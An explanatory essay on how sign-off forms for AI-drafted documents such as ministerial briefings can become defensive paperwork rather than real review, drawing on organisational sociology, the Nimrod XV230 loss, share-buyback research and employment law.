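# Sign-off forms for AI drafts: how to tell real review from defensive paperwork

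## What a review form is for and how it can lose touch with review

A sign-off form is a form or checklist that a named person completes to approve a document. Organisations increasingly attach one to each AI draft, meaning a text that an AI system wrote wholly or largely and that goes out under the name of a person or an organisation. A signature makes the form an attestation, which is a signed statement that somebody carried out a stated check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, points out that guidelines for deploying AI commonly require a qualified person to check an output before it takes effect. An organisation can easily present a completed form as evidence of that check, even if nobody carried it out. Sociologists have studied since the 1970s how an organisation's paperwork comes to differ from its actual work, and most of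 their findings apply to AI drafts with little adjustment.

Suppose an AI system drafts a transport minister's briefings, about forty a week, from departmental files and published reports. Before each briefing reaches the minister, one of four officials fills in a twelve-item form. Item 1 reads "I have read the whole briefing", and item 4 reads "Every figure matches the source cited for it". Item 7 covers whether each law and report in the briefing exists, and item 11 covers whether the briefing gives a fair account of the evidence. The official ticks the items, then signs and dates the form. The minister has no time to study about forty forms a week and just checks that each one is signed.

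A briefing on rural bus subsidies has all twelve boxes ticked on its review form. According to the briefing, a pilot scheme raised passenger numbers by 14 per cent, but the evaluation cited in its footnote found a rise of 4 per cent.

### Three jobs for one form

The form's most obvious job was to help the official find the error. Item 4 is a reminder to open the evaluation, where the official would see the figure 4 instead of the draft's 14 and send the briefing back. A form can help in this way only if it changes what the official does before signing.

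A form also leaves a record for later tracing. Suppose the minister repeats the 14 per cent in parliament and a journalist notices. The department now needs to know which version of the briefing went into the folder, who handled it and when. A dated form attached to a numbered version provides those details even if the official never opened the evaluation, and the department can then look for other briefings that reused the number. But the tick beside item 4 would record a check that never happened, and anyone who later relied on it would be worse off than with no form at all.

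The signature on a review form also settles in advance who answers for the document. An AI system cannot meaningfully explain itself to a parliamentary committee, and without a form the department might spend a week establishing whether the policy team, the private office or whoever configured the software was responsible for the briefing.

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) treat the last two jobs as distinct properties in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for applications of large language models. Traceability means that a mechanism leaves a record from which someone can reconstruct a decision. Role clarity means that the mechanism leads to a named person who must answer for it. In one of their running examples, which is close to the minister's office, a public servant uses a language model to draft a policy note. They want a named professional to keep responsibility,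 the text to be traceable to its sources, and the affected citizen to have a way to contest the result. An office could meet all three requirements and still send the minister a wrong number, but it could correct the mistake faster and would know whom to ask. So finding that a form catches no errors is not enough reason to abolish it.

This is a reason to be honest about which job the form does. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that documentation is the cheapest mechanism and the easiest to mistake for accountability. They adopt a definition of accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify what happened, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A signature identifies the actor, but someone else has to act as the forum, and nobody in the minister's office has yet asked a signer any questions.

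A signature can serve its purpose even when nobody writes it by hand. In 2011 President Obama, while abroad, authorised an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, to sign legislation. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) cites the case in discussing "boundary objects", texts that different parties rely on for different purposes without needing to agree on why they are valuable. The paper's more important example is "hard look" review, the doctrine under which American courts expect an agency to give detailed reasons for a regulation. Courts can treat the visible effort in those reasons as evidence of the agency's commitment, which works as long as producing the text requires doing the thinking. Once AI can produce the text without that process, purposes that were once served together become separate. The paper calls this "second-order decoupling".

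The same argument helps to explain why an office would want a form for AI drafts. When an official wrote the bus briefing by hand, the briefing was some evidence that a person had opened the evaluation. Even a good AI draft is not evidence of that, so the office asks for a separate document to provide it. But someone can also fill in the form without doing the review, since ticking twelve boxes takes about twelve seconds.

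### Why organisations keep procedures they do not carry out

Laziness or dishonesty could explain why an office keeps using a form that does not do its first job. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), the article on which most later work on the subject builds, offers an explanation that is less obvious but more useful to people who design forms.

They begin by separating an organisation's formal structure from its daily work. Formal structure is the blueprint of departments, positions, programmes and procedures, and the goals that tie them together. Theories of the time, which went back to Max Weber's work on bureaucracy, assumed that organisations have formal structures because these coordinate and control work well. But field research repeatedly found that people often broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented, and made inspection so vague that it controlled very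 little. An explanation of why formal structure spreads therefore could not assume that it governs what people do.

Meyer and Rowan looked for the cause outside the organisation. Laws, professions, public opinion and the courts' ideas of negligence define certain structures as rational, and organisations adopt them. Meyer and Rowan call these shared beliefs "myths", whether or not they are true. A myth presents a social purpose as a technical one and sets rules for pursuing it. It is also so well established that a single organisation has little choice about following it, and people accept it independently of any evaluation of its effect on results. "A human reviews every AI output" fits this description. It turns the purpose, advice that a minister can trust, into a procedure with numbered items, and an office that declined to adopt one would have to explain why, especially if an embarrassment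 had prompted the demand.

Two of the article's examples resemble sign-off forms. A "No Smoking" sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Firms commission econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes, because the analyses reassure investors before a plan goes ahead and let managers show that they acted prudently if it fails.

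Structures adopted for such reasons then get in the way of the work. They take time and effort away from getting things done. They are also general, while the work is particular. The minister's one-paragraph note about a ribbon-cutting goes through the same twelve items as a thirty-page paper on rail franchising, and the items suit neither. Approved rules also conflict with each other. The office must review thoroughly and have the folder ready by six o'clock, and both demands are equally legitimate.

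The article considers four ways out and finds each of them only partial. Translated to the minister's office, they run as follows:

- The office could refuse the form. It would then have to prove by other means that its briefings are reliable, which is hard, and it would give up the credit that comes with the form.
- It could apply the form with complete rigour and let everything else wait. Ministers and departments would soon lose patience.
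- It could admit openly that the form does not match the work. That would destroy the reassurance for which the form exists.
- It could promise a better form next year, and so concede that this year's is no good.

Organisations instead decouple practice from the formal procedure. They keep the procedure intact but let practice vary, so a lasting gap opens between the two. Meyer and Rowan describe several ways they do this. Managers delegate the activity to professionals and stay out of it. Goals become vague, or a category replaces a result, as when hospitals aim to treat patients, whether or not they cure them. Above all, organisations avoid information about performance. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore data on cure rates. The equivalent in the minister's office is a monthly report showing that 100 per cent of briefings had a completed form, with no column for errors found.

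A "logic of confidence and good faith", as the article calls it, protects this arrangement from the awkward question that could bring it down. People assume that colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and they sustain the assumption through avoidance, discretion and overlooking, three habits the article takes from the sociologist Erving Goffman. The head of the private office does not ask how long the official spent on the bus briefing, because asking would suggest that the ticks might not be true. Inspection is unwelcome for the same reason. It is a public act of control that treats competence and good faith as open questions, and it lowers morale even when it finds nothing. Outside the organisation, boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies mostly take credentials and categories at face value because doing so is more stable than checking. The minister who looks for the signature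 and turns the page is behaving as the theory predicts.

The article also claims that organisations that adopt the approved structures gain legitimacy and resources, which makes them more likely to survive regardless of how well they produce anything. A defence contractor may get paid for following agreed procedures even if the product does not work. This effect is stronger when outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Customers and governments can inspect each car that a manufacturer sells, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. A ministerial briefing is more like the graduate, because its errors may surface months later or never. Until they do, people have little besides the form by which to judge its quality.

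Decoupling is therefore not the same as fraud. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence it produces is "in no way fraudulent", because people who keep up appearances also commit themselves to making things work in practice. An official who ticks item 4 without reading it may well ring a statistician whenever a number looks odd, and that unrecorded call may be the office's best check. But this defence is limited, because the article is about confidence in organisations and an attestation is one person's statement about one document. The tick beside item 4 is still untrue, even if the office's arrangement is an understandable adaptation.

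The 1977 article is theoretical. It offers six propositions, suggests studies that might test them, and expressly takes no position on whether decoupled organisations are good for society. Later fieldwork supports the point about fraud. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses developed locally, without coordination across the firm, some were intentional and others emerged unplanned. Four officials with a deadline and no instructions on how to review could similarly produce twelve reflexive ticks without anyone having decided to.

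The theory also faces a serious objection. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, find an ambiguity at its centre. If people take a procedure for granted as necessary and effective, it ought to shape what they do. If they privately doubt it and maintain it for show, it lacks the acceptance that the theory attributes to it. In a later work, cited in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014), Tolbert and Zucker wondered whether a decoupled structure can keep its symbolic power once everybody knows that it has almost no effect on behaviour. By the same reasoning, a form that nobody follows reassures the minister only while the minister knows less than the signers do. A useful test is therefore to ask one of the four officials whether they would rely on a form that another of the four had signed.

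### Unread drafts and undetectable errors

In the failure described so far, people do not do what the procedure prescribes. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) review existing research and argue that attention to this gap between policy and practice has hidden a gap between means and ends, which they consider more common today and more consequential. In this second case, the organisation follows the procedure faithfully, but the procedure does not produce its intended result.

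Tuesday's bus briefing is a case of policy–practice decoupling. The form called for a comparison of figures with sources, and nobody made it.

On Wednesday a different official reviews a briefing on cycle lanes. She spends forty minutes on it, opens every source, and finds that each figure matches. But the briefing omits a second evaluation, which found that the benefits vanished within a year. The AI system never retrieved that evaluation, and nothing in the text shows that a study is missing. None of the form's twelve items requires her to look beyond the sources already cited. Item 11 requires a fair account of the evidence, and as far as she can tell the briefing gives one. This is an example of means–ends decoupling, because she ticks every item honestly and the minister is still misinformed.

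The two failures need different repairs. Haack and Schoeneborn explain that policy–practice decoupling depends on onlookers' trust. The gap between policy and practice becomes hard to maintain when onlookers stop trusting the organisation, start monitoring whether it does what it adopted, and penalise it if it does not. Means–ends decoupling is a technical problem of design and effectiveness. On Tuesday the official was not reading, so closer supervision would have improved the review, but a literature search tool or a second reader who knows the cycling research would not. Either of those would have helped on Wednesday, when closer supervision would have made no difference.

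Haack and Schoeneborn go further and object to calling both things decoupling. The original concept is about how organisations win acceptance through symbols, with goals that people construct and revise as they go. The newer one is about whether procedures serve a fixed goal. Using one word for both may well muddle a theory of organisations, but it is tolerable when judging a form, because the goal of keeping wrong or misleading briefings from the minister is reasonably fixed.

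The repairs can also interfere with each other. The management scholar Frank Wijen argued, about environmental and social standards, that strictly enforcing compliance may reduce the chance of achieving the goal. Something similar could easily happen in the minister's office. If the department reacts to the bus affair by requiring a written log entry for each figure checked, Wednesday's official will spend her forty minutes on the log and have no time to consider what the draft omits. In their reply to Wijen, Haack and Schoeneborn call the supposed trade-off too static, because organisations that make public promises sometimes come under pressure to keep them, and practice then moves back into line with procedure. That can happen, but a form does not guarantee that it will.

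According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that monitor activities whose link to results is unclear develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves constantly, and shift resources away from their core goals. In the transport ministry, for example, the discovery of the missing evaluation might lead officials to add a thirteenth item about omitted evidence to the form, then require a second signature and appoint a coordinator to chase late forms. Everyone involved would be sincere, but reviewers would have no new way to find an omitted study.

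It can be very difficult to tell from the outside which failure has occurred. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at the USENIX Security conference contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. A nonexistent reference is easy to detect by looking it up, so the peer reviewers evidently did not look these up. The figure is compatible with both policy–practice decoupling, where the procedure included looking up references but reviewers didn't do it, and means–ends decoupling, where the procedure never included it.

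### Protecting the minister or protecting the signer

The people who sign might prefer a form that does little, and neither kind of decoupling explains why. The best guide to this preference is the accounting scholar Michael Power. His book *The Audit Society* is subtitled *Rituals of Verification*, a phrase that suits any check people perform largely for the comfort it gives.

Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to chartered accountants, distinguishes primary from secondary risk. In auditing, the primary risk is that a company's financial statements are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditors lose money or reputation over it. Power argues that professions, insurers and governments, whose business is to handle primary risks for other people, put a growing share of their effort into managing their own secondary risks. In the minister's office,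 the primary risk is that the minister acts on a false number, and the secondary risk is that the official gets the blame. Ticking item 4 may help protect the official from blame even if they haven't opened the evaluation, but it助 reduces the risk of a false number only if they have.

Defensive documentation is records that people make mainly to show later that they took due care. Power's examples suggest that such records become less informative. University references for students became blander over the years as referees protected themselves, so employers learned to discount them and hired consultants to make enquiries instead. Comments on a sign-off form could become bland too, changing from "I could not find support for paragraph 3" to "Reviewed, no issues".

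Power does not fault a teacher, doctor or accountant for investing in avoiding blame. He calls this "completely rational" in the lecture, and none of them can sensibly stop alone, but the harm is collective. As procedures become more detailed, people worry more about being seen to depart from them and think less about the original danger. Power (2008) adds in *Organized Uncertainty* that risk management creates demands for evidence of action, which lead to new risks to reputation. The form introduced such a risk, because leaving item 9 blank is now embarrassing even if the briefing is flawless.

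In the lecture, Power argues from examples and does not measure how much effort goes into each kind of risk. Power also concedes that the two risks may be the same where an organisation's main asset is its reputation. This is partly true of a minister's office. If a wrong figure would be noticed the next morning, an official who cares only about avoiding blame still has good reason to open the evaluation. But if an error would be noticed late or never, as with the study missing from the cycling briefing, the completed form is enough to protect the signer, and self-interest gives them no reason to look further.

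### Ceremonial and substantive review of AI output

In recent work on AI oversight, Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning. For a sign-off form, a slightly sharper working definition is that review is substantive when the reviewer reads and checks the draft in a way that could lead them to change or reject it. Ceremonial compliance means completing the visible part of the procedure without doing the work it stands for. A reviewer who reads closely and changes nothing may still have reviewed substantively, if a wrong figure would have stopped the briefing. Tuesday's sign-off did not meet this definition, because nothing in the draft could have stopped the briefing.

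Substantive review can still fail, as it did on Wednesday. "Substantive" describes the reviewers' work, not its outcome, so honest, attentive reviewers may sign a form and still miss a whole class of errors.

Chaturvedi and colleagues found repeated warnings in the literature that review of AI output becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or when the output is fluent enough. The second cause is specific to AI drafts. The false sentence "Passenger numbers rose by 14 per cent" reads as well as the true one, so the official can't tell from the prose where to look. Real review requires the evidence itself, citations to what the system retrieved, some indication of uncertainty, and clear criteria. Chaturvedi and colleagues also note that most independent evaluations of such oversight took place under simulated conditions, so the warning rests more on agreement than on measurements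 from working offices.

Sometimes the signer is unable to review the draft properly. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but in practice lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently. Their perspective article gives no estimate of how common this is. Their term avoids the suggestion in "ceremonial" that the reviewer is just going through the motions. An official may try hard and still be unable to review anything, for instance because she doesn't have permission to open the database that holds the sources. Her form will look like everyone else's, but the fault lies with whoever designed the arrangement.

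Kasneci and Kasneci also point out that a high rate of unchanged approvals may mean either that the model is very good or that the review is ceremonial. Suppose that after six months the minister's office has 1,040 completed forms, and officials have not sent back a single briefing. If the AI system almost never errs, diligent review would produce this result. But if one draft in fifty contained a wrong figure, about twenty drafts were wrong, and officials who caught even half of them would have sent back about ten. The forms are identical in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, someone has to go back to the drafts and independently estimate how many were wrong.

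## Ask why the form was introduced

Finding out where the form came from takes an afternoon, while estimating how many past drafts were wrong can take weeks. It involves learning who asked for the form, what had just happened when they asked, and which error each item would have caught if someone had carried it out. The answers give a fair idea of which errors the form could catch.

Anyone with a copy of the form and a list of known errors can compare the two. In the minister's office, the wrong figure in the bus briefing matches item 4, but no item matches the missing study in the cycling briefing. Checking whether each item matches an error is also useful. An item that matches none may still guard against something rare and serious, but somebody in the office should be able to say what it is.

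A form like the minister's could have either of two histories. In one, the head of the private office sorts the office's thirty corrections from last year by cause. Fourteen were for figures that differed from their source, nine for omitted evidence that changed the conclusion, five for descriptions of a policy that had since changed, and two for citations of reports that did not exist. A form written from this list would give most of its space to figures and missing evidence. It would probably also include an instruction to search for other evaluations, since nobody had done so in nine of the cases.

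In the other case, a newspaper reveals that a different department published a paper with invented references. A parliamentary committee writes to every department to ask what controls it has, with a reply due by Friday. An official drafts a twelve-item form that covers whatever the letter mentioned. Item 7, on whether each cited law and report exists, is there because of the newspaper story. The form has no item on omitted evidence because no critic had asked about it.

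The Friday form would still catch an invented reference if the reviewer carried out item 7. But its items address the critics' worries, and any overlap with the office's own errors is luck.

A form built from past errors lists only the errors that somebody noticed. Journalists look up figures, but few people notice that a study is missing, so omissions are probably more common than nine in thirty. The list also goes out of date. When the supplier updates the AI system, invented references may become rare while a new fault appears, and reviewers using a form based on last year's corrections will still be looking for the old one.

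### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, in 2006 is an unusually well-documented case of people signing for a review that had not happened. On 2 September, the plane caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started when escaped fuel, most likely from an overflow during refuelling, reached a very hot air duct in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to.

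The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated at the defence secretary's request. The executive summary of his *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, its successor added a further hot-air system in about 1979, and the permanent refuelling equipment followed in about 1989. The hazard had therefore been in the aircraft for well over a decade, and the Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a study that should have found it.

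That study was a safety case, which Haddon-Cave defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It was meant to identify, assess and reduce catastrophic hazards before they could cause an accident. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's had already begun in April 2001 and went on until March 2005, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

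BAE Systems, the aerospace company, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards marked "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Many had only a vague recommendation for further work beside them. One was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, which carried both labels. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave its customer the impression that the task was finished, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open.

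The customer and the adviser could have discovered this by reading the reports. The project team had delegated the job to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, and it signed off the reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and classified hazard H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that proper skill, care and attention at this stage would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

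He called the safety case a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise", and explained that the participants assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. *A "Normal" Accident*, a column in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, quotes the review's description of them as "merely documenting something they already knew". Somebody who is already sure of the answer will treat an open hazard as a blank cell to fill in. An official who thinks that the AI system is reliable is in much the same position with item 4.

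The origin of the safety case fits this explanation. According to the JPT column, safety cases grew out of British regulations after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, so the requirement came from studying a disaster in a different industry. On the Nimrod itself, fuel system leaks rose from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000, and nobody was analysing the trend. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Engineers who had started from the record of leaks and ruptures, and asked what would happen if both occurred in one place, would probably have reached H73 early.

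The people involved also worked for an organisation whose priorities included cutting costs, and reading several volumes of hazard analysis did not help with that. *The Nimrod Review* describes a defence logistics organisation whose main concern was a programme of change that aimed to cut output costs by 20 per cent in five years. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) quotes a former senior officer who recalled that by 2004 anyone who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of the budget.

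Nimrod is one case, and Haddon-Cave examined it because the aircraft crashed. Nobody has examined the safety cases of aircraft that did not crash as thoroughly. The JPT columnist paraphrases Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, as saying that if you look closely at an engineering project that went well, you will find muddle there too. So we cannot tell from this case how often sign-offs are empty. It does show that three organisations can spend four years on a document, include an independent adviser, and still have people sign for reports they have not read.

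### Fantasy documents and safety work

Two ideas from the study of risk help describe what such documents are for. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans to handle events that organisations had little experience of and probably could not control, such as a huge oil spill in open water or the evacuation of a crowded area after a nuclear accident. Planners write them by treating the unfamiliar event as a larger version of something they have handled before, and the plans persuade the public and regulators that somebody is in control. Clarke thought planners could sincerely believe in these plans, since they had nothing to test them against.

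A sign-off form is partly fantasy if one of its items commits the signer to something no signer could deliver. Item 11 of the minister's form comes close, as the cycling briefing showed, while item 4 requires only a comparison that anybody with the sources can make. So it makes more sense to judge each item separately than to call a whole form a fantasy.

The label fits the Nimrod safety case rather badly. Its compilers had access to the aircraft and decades of maintenance records, and were well able to find the fire risk. Rae and Provan (2019) offer a better fit in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They define safety work as the activities an organisation carries out mainly to manage safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury itself. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may contribute to the safety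 of work but also has other purposes, and that nobody can understand it without knowing those purposes.

Their model divides safety work into four kinds, which *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, lists with short definitions. They translate easily to the minister's office:

- Social safety work affirms that people value safety. The form tells new officials that the office cares about accuracy.
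- Demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders. The form gives the department something to send to the parliamentary committee.
- Administrative safety work sets rules and follows them. Each completed form satisfies the rule that every briefing must have one.
- Physical safety work changes the environment in which people work. The form does none of this, but software that displayed the source beside each figure would.

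An office can do a lot of social, demonstrated and administrative work without making a wrong figure easier to spot. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on these three kinds of work and struggled to do physical safety work within their organisations. They often couldn't say what a given task was meant to achieve. This suggests asking whoever owns a sign-off form what a particular item is for. "The template had it" is a common answer, and it is informative.

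*Smoke Screen Safety* objects that the four categories leave out what matters most, helping people deal with risk. The objection has some force here, since an official's unrecorded call to a statistician does not obviously belong to any of the four. Rae and Provan also set out their argument that safety work is *primarily* performance as a model, and they do not measure how much safety work is performance and how much is prevention.

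### When announcing a policy is enough

Research on American companies suggests that a form adopted to satisfy critics can keep their approval even when it is empty, so the organization may feel little pressure to put real review behind it.

A share buyback plan is a board's permission for the company to buy some of its own shares. Investors tend to welcome one because it suggests managers are confident about the company and will hand spare cash to shareholders instead of wasting it. But the plan sets no date for buying, and managers can buy few shares or none. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) saw a chance to use these plans to measure, across many organisations, the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan had described in theory.

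Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized American firms from 1985 to 1991, when shareholders were pressing for more control over managers. These firms adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Over the five years after adopting a plan, firms bought an average of 9 per cent a year of the shares the plan allowed.

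Firms bought back fewer shares where the chief executive had more power over the board, for instance because the chief executive also chaired it or had been in post before most of the directors arrived. They also bought back fewer if they shared directors with firms that had not carried out their own plans. Westphal and Zajac thought these directors had learned that a company could announce a plan, do little about it and suffer no harm. Experience also carried over between policies, since firms that had earlier adopted executive incentive plans without granting the shares went on to buy fewer shares under their buyback plans.

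These effects are statistically reliable but small. When a chief executive's power was one standard deviation above average, yearly purchases were about 0.4 percentage points lower. Firms whose linked companies had bought none of their authorised shares bought about two percentage points less than firms whose linked companies had bought all of them. Power and imitation therefore explain part of why plans went unfulfilled, but more ordinary causes, such as a price war or an unexpected research bill, could explain much of the rest.

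The buyback study does not test whether investors rewarded the announcements. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) provides evidence of such a reward for the incentive plans. These were meant to tie executives' pay to the company's performance, but in 54 per cent of cases the firms granted no shares under them. Data from more than 400 corporations over ten years showed that share prices could rise significantly when a firm adopted a plan, even if it never used it. Adoption also made other, more substantial reforms of the board less likely. This second finding matters more for sign-off forms. Ticking a form without real review takes only seconds, but it can satisfy a demand that would otherwise have led to something better, such as more reviewers.

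In the 2001 paper, Westphal and Zajac report that a separate study of theirs found no sign that the market valued buyback plans less as evidence of unfulfilled ones accumulated. They also found that investors had once disliked such announcements. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) recounts that the reaction turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, when shared beliefs about what good companies do also changed. A parliamentary committee that receives one letter about a department's review form has less reason and fewer means to check what the letter says than investors, who have money at stake and analysts to advise them.

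Finance researchers have reached milder conclusions about buybacks. David Ikenberry, whose work the University of Illinois News Bureau describes in *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises*, found that a handful of companies seemed to be trying to mislead the market but that phantom programmes were rare. The two sets of findings are compatible. A firm that buys slowly over several years and a firm that never meant to buy can look alike in any one year, so a low yearly average is evidence of a gap between plan and practice but only weak evidence of intent. Similarly, an office that introduced its form just after a scandal may have done so sincerely.

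### Why a defensive origin does not make a form useless

Buybacks also show how a symbolic policy can become more real. From January 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, required companies to disclose in their quarterly and annual reports how many shares they had bought back. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked the 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies were more likely to complete them than before. Other changes in 2004 may have contributed to the increase. But companies presumably announced buybacks for much the same reasons as in 2003, while outsiders could now compare the announcements with the purchases.

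Safety cases went through something similar after Nimrod. Despite what he had found, Haddon-Cave recommended keeping them, but he wanted the ministry to write them in-house, make them shorter and more proportionate, and rename them "risk cases". In a 2013 speech he complained of obscure language, audits that covered only process, and documents that went straight onto a shelf, and he repeated a principle from an earlier inquiry that a safety case should be an aid to thinking. A later British military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, gives a worked example but warns readers not to use it as a template, because the thought that goes into the argument matters most. In the example, a claim that aircrew are in practice needs evidence that the annual plan allocates enough flying hours, as well as logbooks and sortie records showing that the crews flew them. A form that asked for both the rule and a record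 of the work would be harder to complete without doing the work, though this doesn't tell us whether units follow the manual any better than their predecessors followed the old regulations.

The closest parallel to a twelve-item form is probably the checklist that surgical teams go through before an operation. Researchers in Toronto who observed operations found that this procedure had both good and bad effects. Lorelei Lingard and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of a Preoperative Checklist and Team Briefing*, counted communication failures, such as information that came too late or missed a key person. After surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists began holding a short briefing guided by a checklist, the average fell from 3.95 failures per operation to 1.31. In about a third of the briefings, observers saw somebody spot a problem, fill a gap in their knowledge or change the plan. In the rest,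 the team went through the items with no visible effect.

The same research group also recorded briefings that did harm. In *Paradoxical Effects of Interprofessional Briefings on OR Team Performance* (2008), Sarah Whyte and colleagues describe some that hid gaps in knowledge, interrupted communication that had been going well, or deepened the divisions between professions. Whether an observer called the checklist a ritual or a safeguard would have depended on which morning they visited.

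The briefings also put three professions in one room, so a nurse who heard the surgeon name the wrong equipment could say so. The minister's form lacks this advantage, because the official ticks the boxes alone at her desk, with nobody there to correct her. The conversation may have been the useful part of the checklist, and a form that copied only the boxes would lose it.

These cases show that a form's defensive origin matters somewhat, but it does not determine how people use the form. An official may take item 4 seriously even though it exists only because a committee wrote a letter, and careful reviewers have sometimes made good use of worse forms. A form based on a careful study of errors can also become a box-ticking exercise once its author moves to another job. But a defensive origin does make it more likely that some items match no error the office makes, and that nobody would notice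 if the checking stopped. It is possible to look for both faults.

### Questions about origin

- Who asked for the form? People who have to correct the errors usually have particular errors in mind. If the request came from a press office, a legal team or an outside committee, expect items that are easy to explain to outsiders, and compare them with the list of past errors before trusting them.
- What happened in the weeks before? An embarrassment in the office itself may have taught it something. An embarrassment elsewhere suggests that the form addresses another organisation's mistake, as the safety-case rules did for the Nimrod.
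- Which known error would each item have caught, and which known errors would have passed all of them? Several items without an error suggest padding. An error without an item is a reason to change the form, or to find a different way of catching it.
- Where did the wording come from? If somebody copied it from another department, ask whether that department has ever sent back a draft because of it. Otherwise the office may have borrowed the habit of not checking along with the text.
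- What else changed on the day the form arrived? Extra time, access to sources or fewer briefings per reviewer suggest that somebody expected real work. If the only other change was an announcement, the form may already have done what its sponsors wanted.
- Has anyone ever deleted an item? A form that loses items as well as gaining them probably has an owner who looks at whether they work. One that has only grown, with a new line after each complaint, has more likely been answering critics all along.

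## Ask what the law gives an organisation for having the form

An office that adopted its form to answer critics may also use it to defend itself in court. Suppose the department publishes the bus briefing, and a bus operator buys twenty vehicles because of the 14 per cent figure, loses money on them and sues. If the court has to decide whether the department took reasonable care, the department's lawyer will produce the completed form as evidence.

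The lawyer can use the form to argue that an official checked this briefing. That argument fails once the operator's lawyer compares the evaluation with the briefing and points to the 4. But the lawyer can also argue that the department had a sensible system and that one official failed to follow it. The error may not defeat this second argument and can even strengthen it, because item 4 shows that the department told the official exactly what to do. A form can therefore protect an organisation even when it has failed to protect the reader.

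How much the form protects an organisation depends on how closely the court examines the review. Reading leaves no trace, so a judge has little evidence of a review besides the paperwork. The judge can accept the form as a sign of care, or ask how long officials had for each briefing and whether they ever sent one back.

### How employers' procedures became evidence of obeying the law

American judges have faced this choice for decades in employment cases. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but did not define it in detail, so employers had to guess what would satisfy a court. They set up grievance procedures, formal evaluations and, later, anti-harassment policies. These structures came to symbolise compliance with the law, first inside organisations and then in the courts. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) calls this process "legal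 endogeneity" because the law's meaning comes partly from within the organisations it regulates.

In rough outline, a vague law makes employers worry about lawsuits, and personnel managers and lawyers recommend a procedure. Other employers copy it until a firm without it looks careless. When an employee sues, the employer shows the procedure to the court. The judge needs some idea of how a fair employer behaves and takes it from common practice. After a few such judgments, adopting the procedure is sound legal advice, whether or not it helps employees.

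Meyer and Rowan had already argued that outsiders tend to take an organisation's structures at face value. Lauren Edelman, the sociologist who developed the theory of legal endogeneity, extended this argument to judges. A judge who is too easily impressed by a procedure can turn it into the legal standard for everybody else, whereas an investor who makes the same mistake loses money.

To test the theory, Edelman and her co-workers took a representative sample of about a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from the 35 years after the Act. They coded how far each judge relied on the employer's structures. A judge might merely mention a grievance procedure, treat it as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, or defer to it by accepting it as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it was any good. Deference became more common over the period.

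Suppose an employee says her manager passed her over for promotion because she is a woman, and her employer produces a written evaluation procedure with scores for each candidate. A judge might scrutinise the procedure, asking who set the scores and whether the manager filled them in after choosing the winner. Another judge might defer to the procedure and infer from its existence that the employer probably chose fairly.

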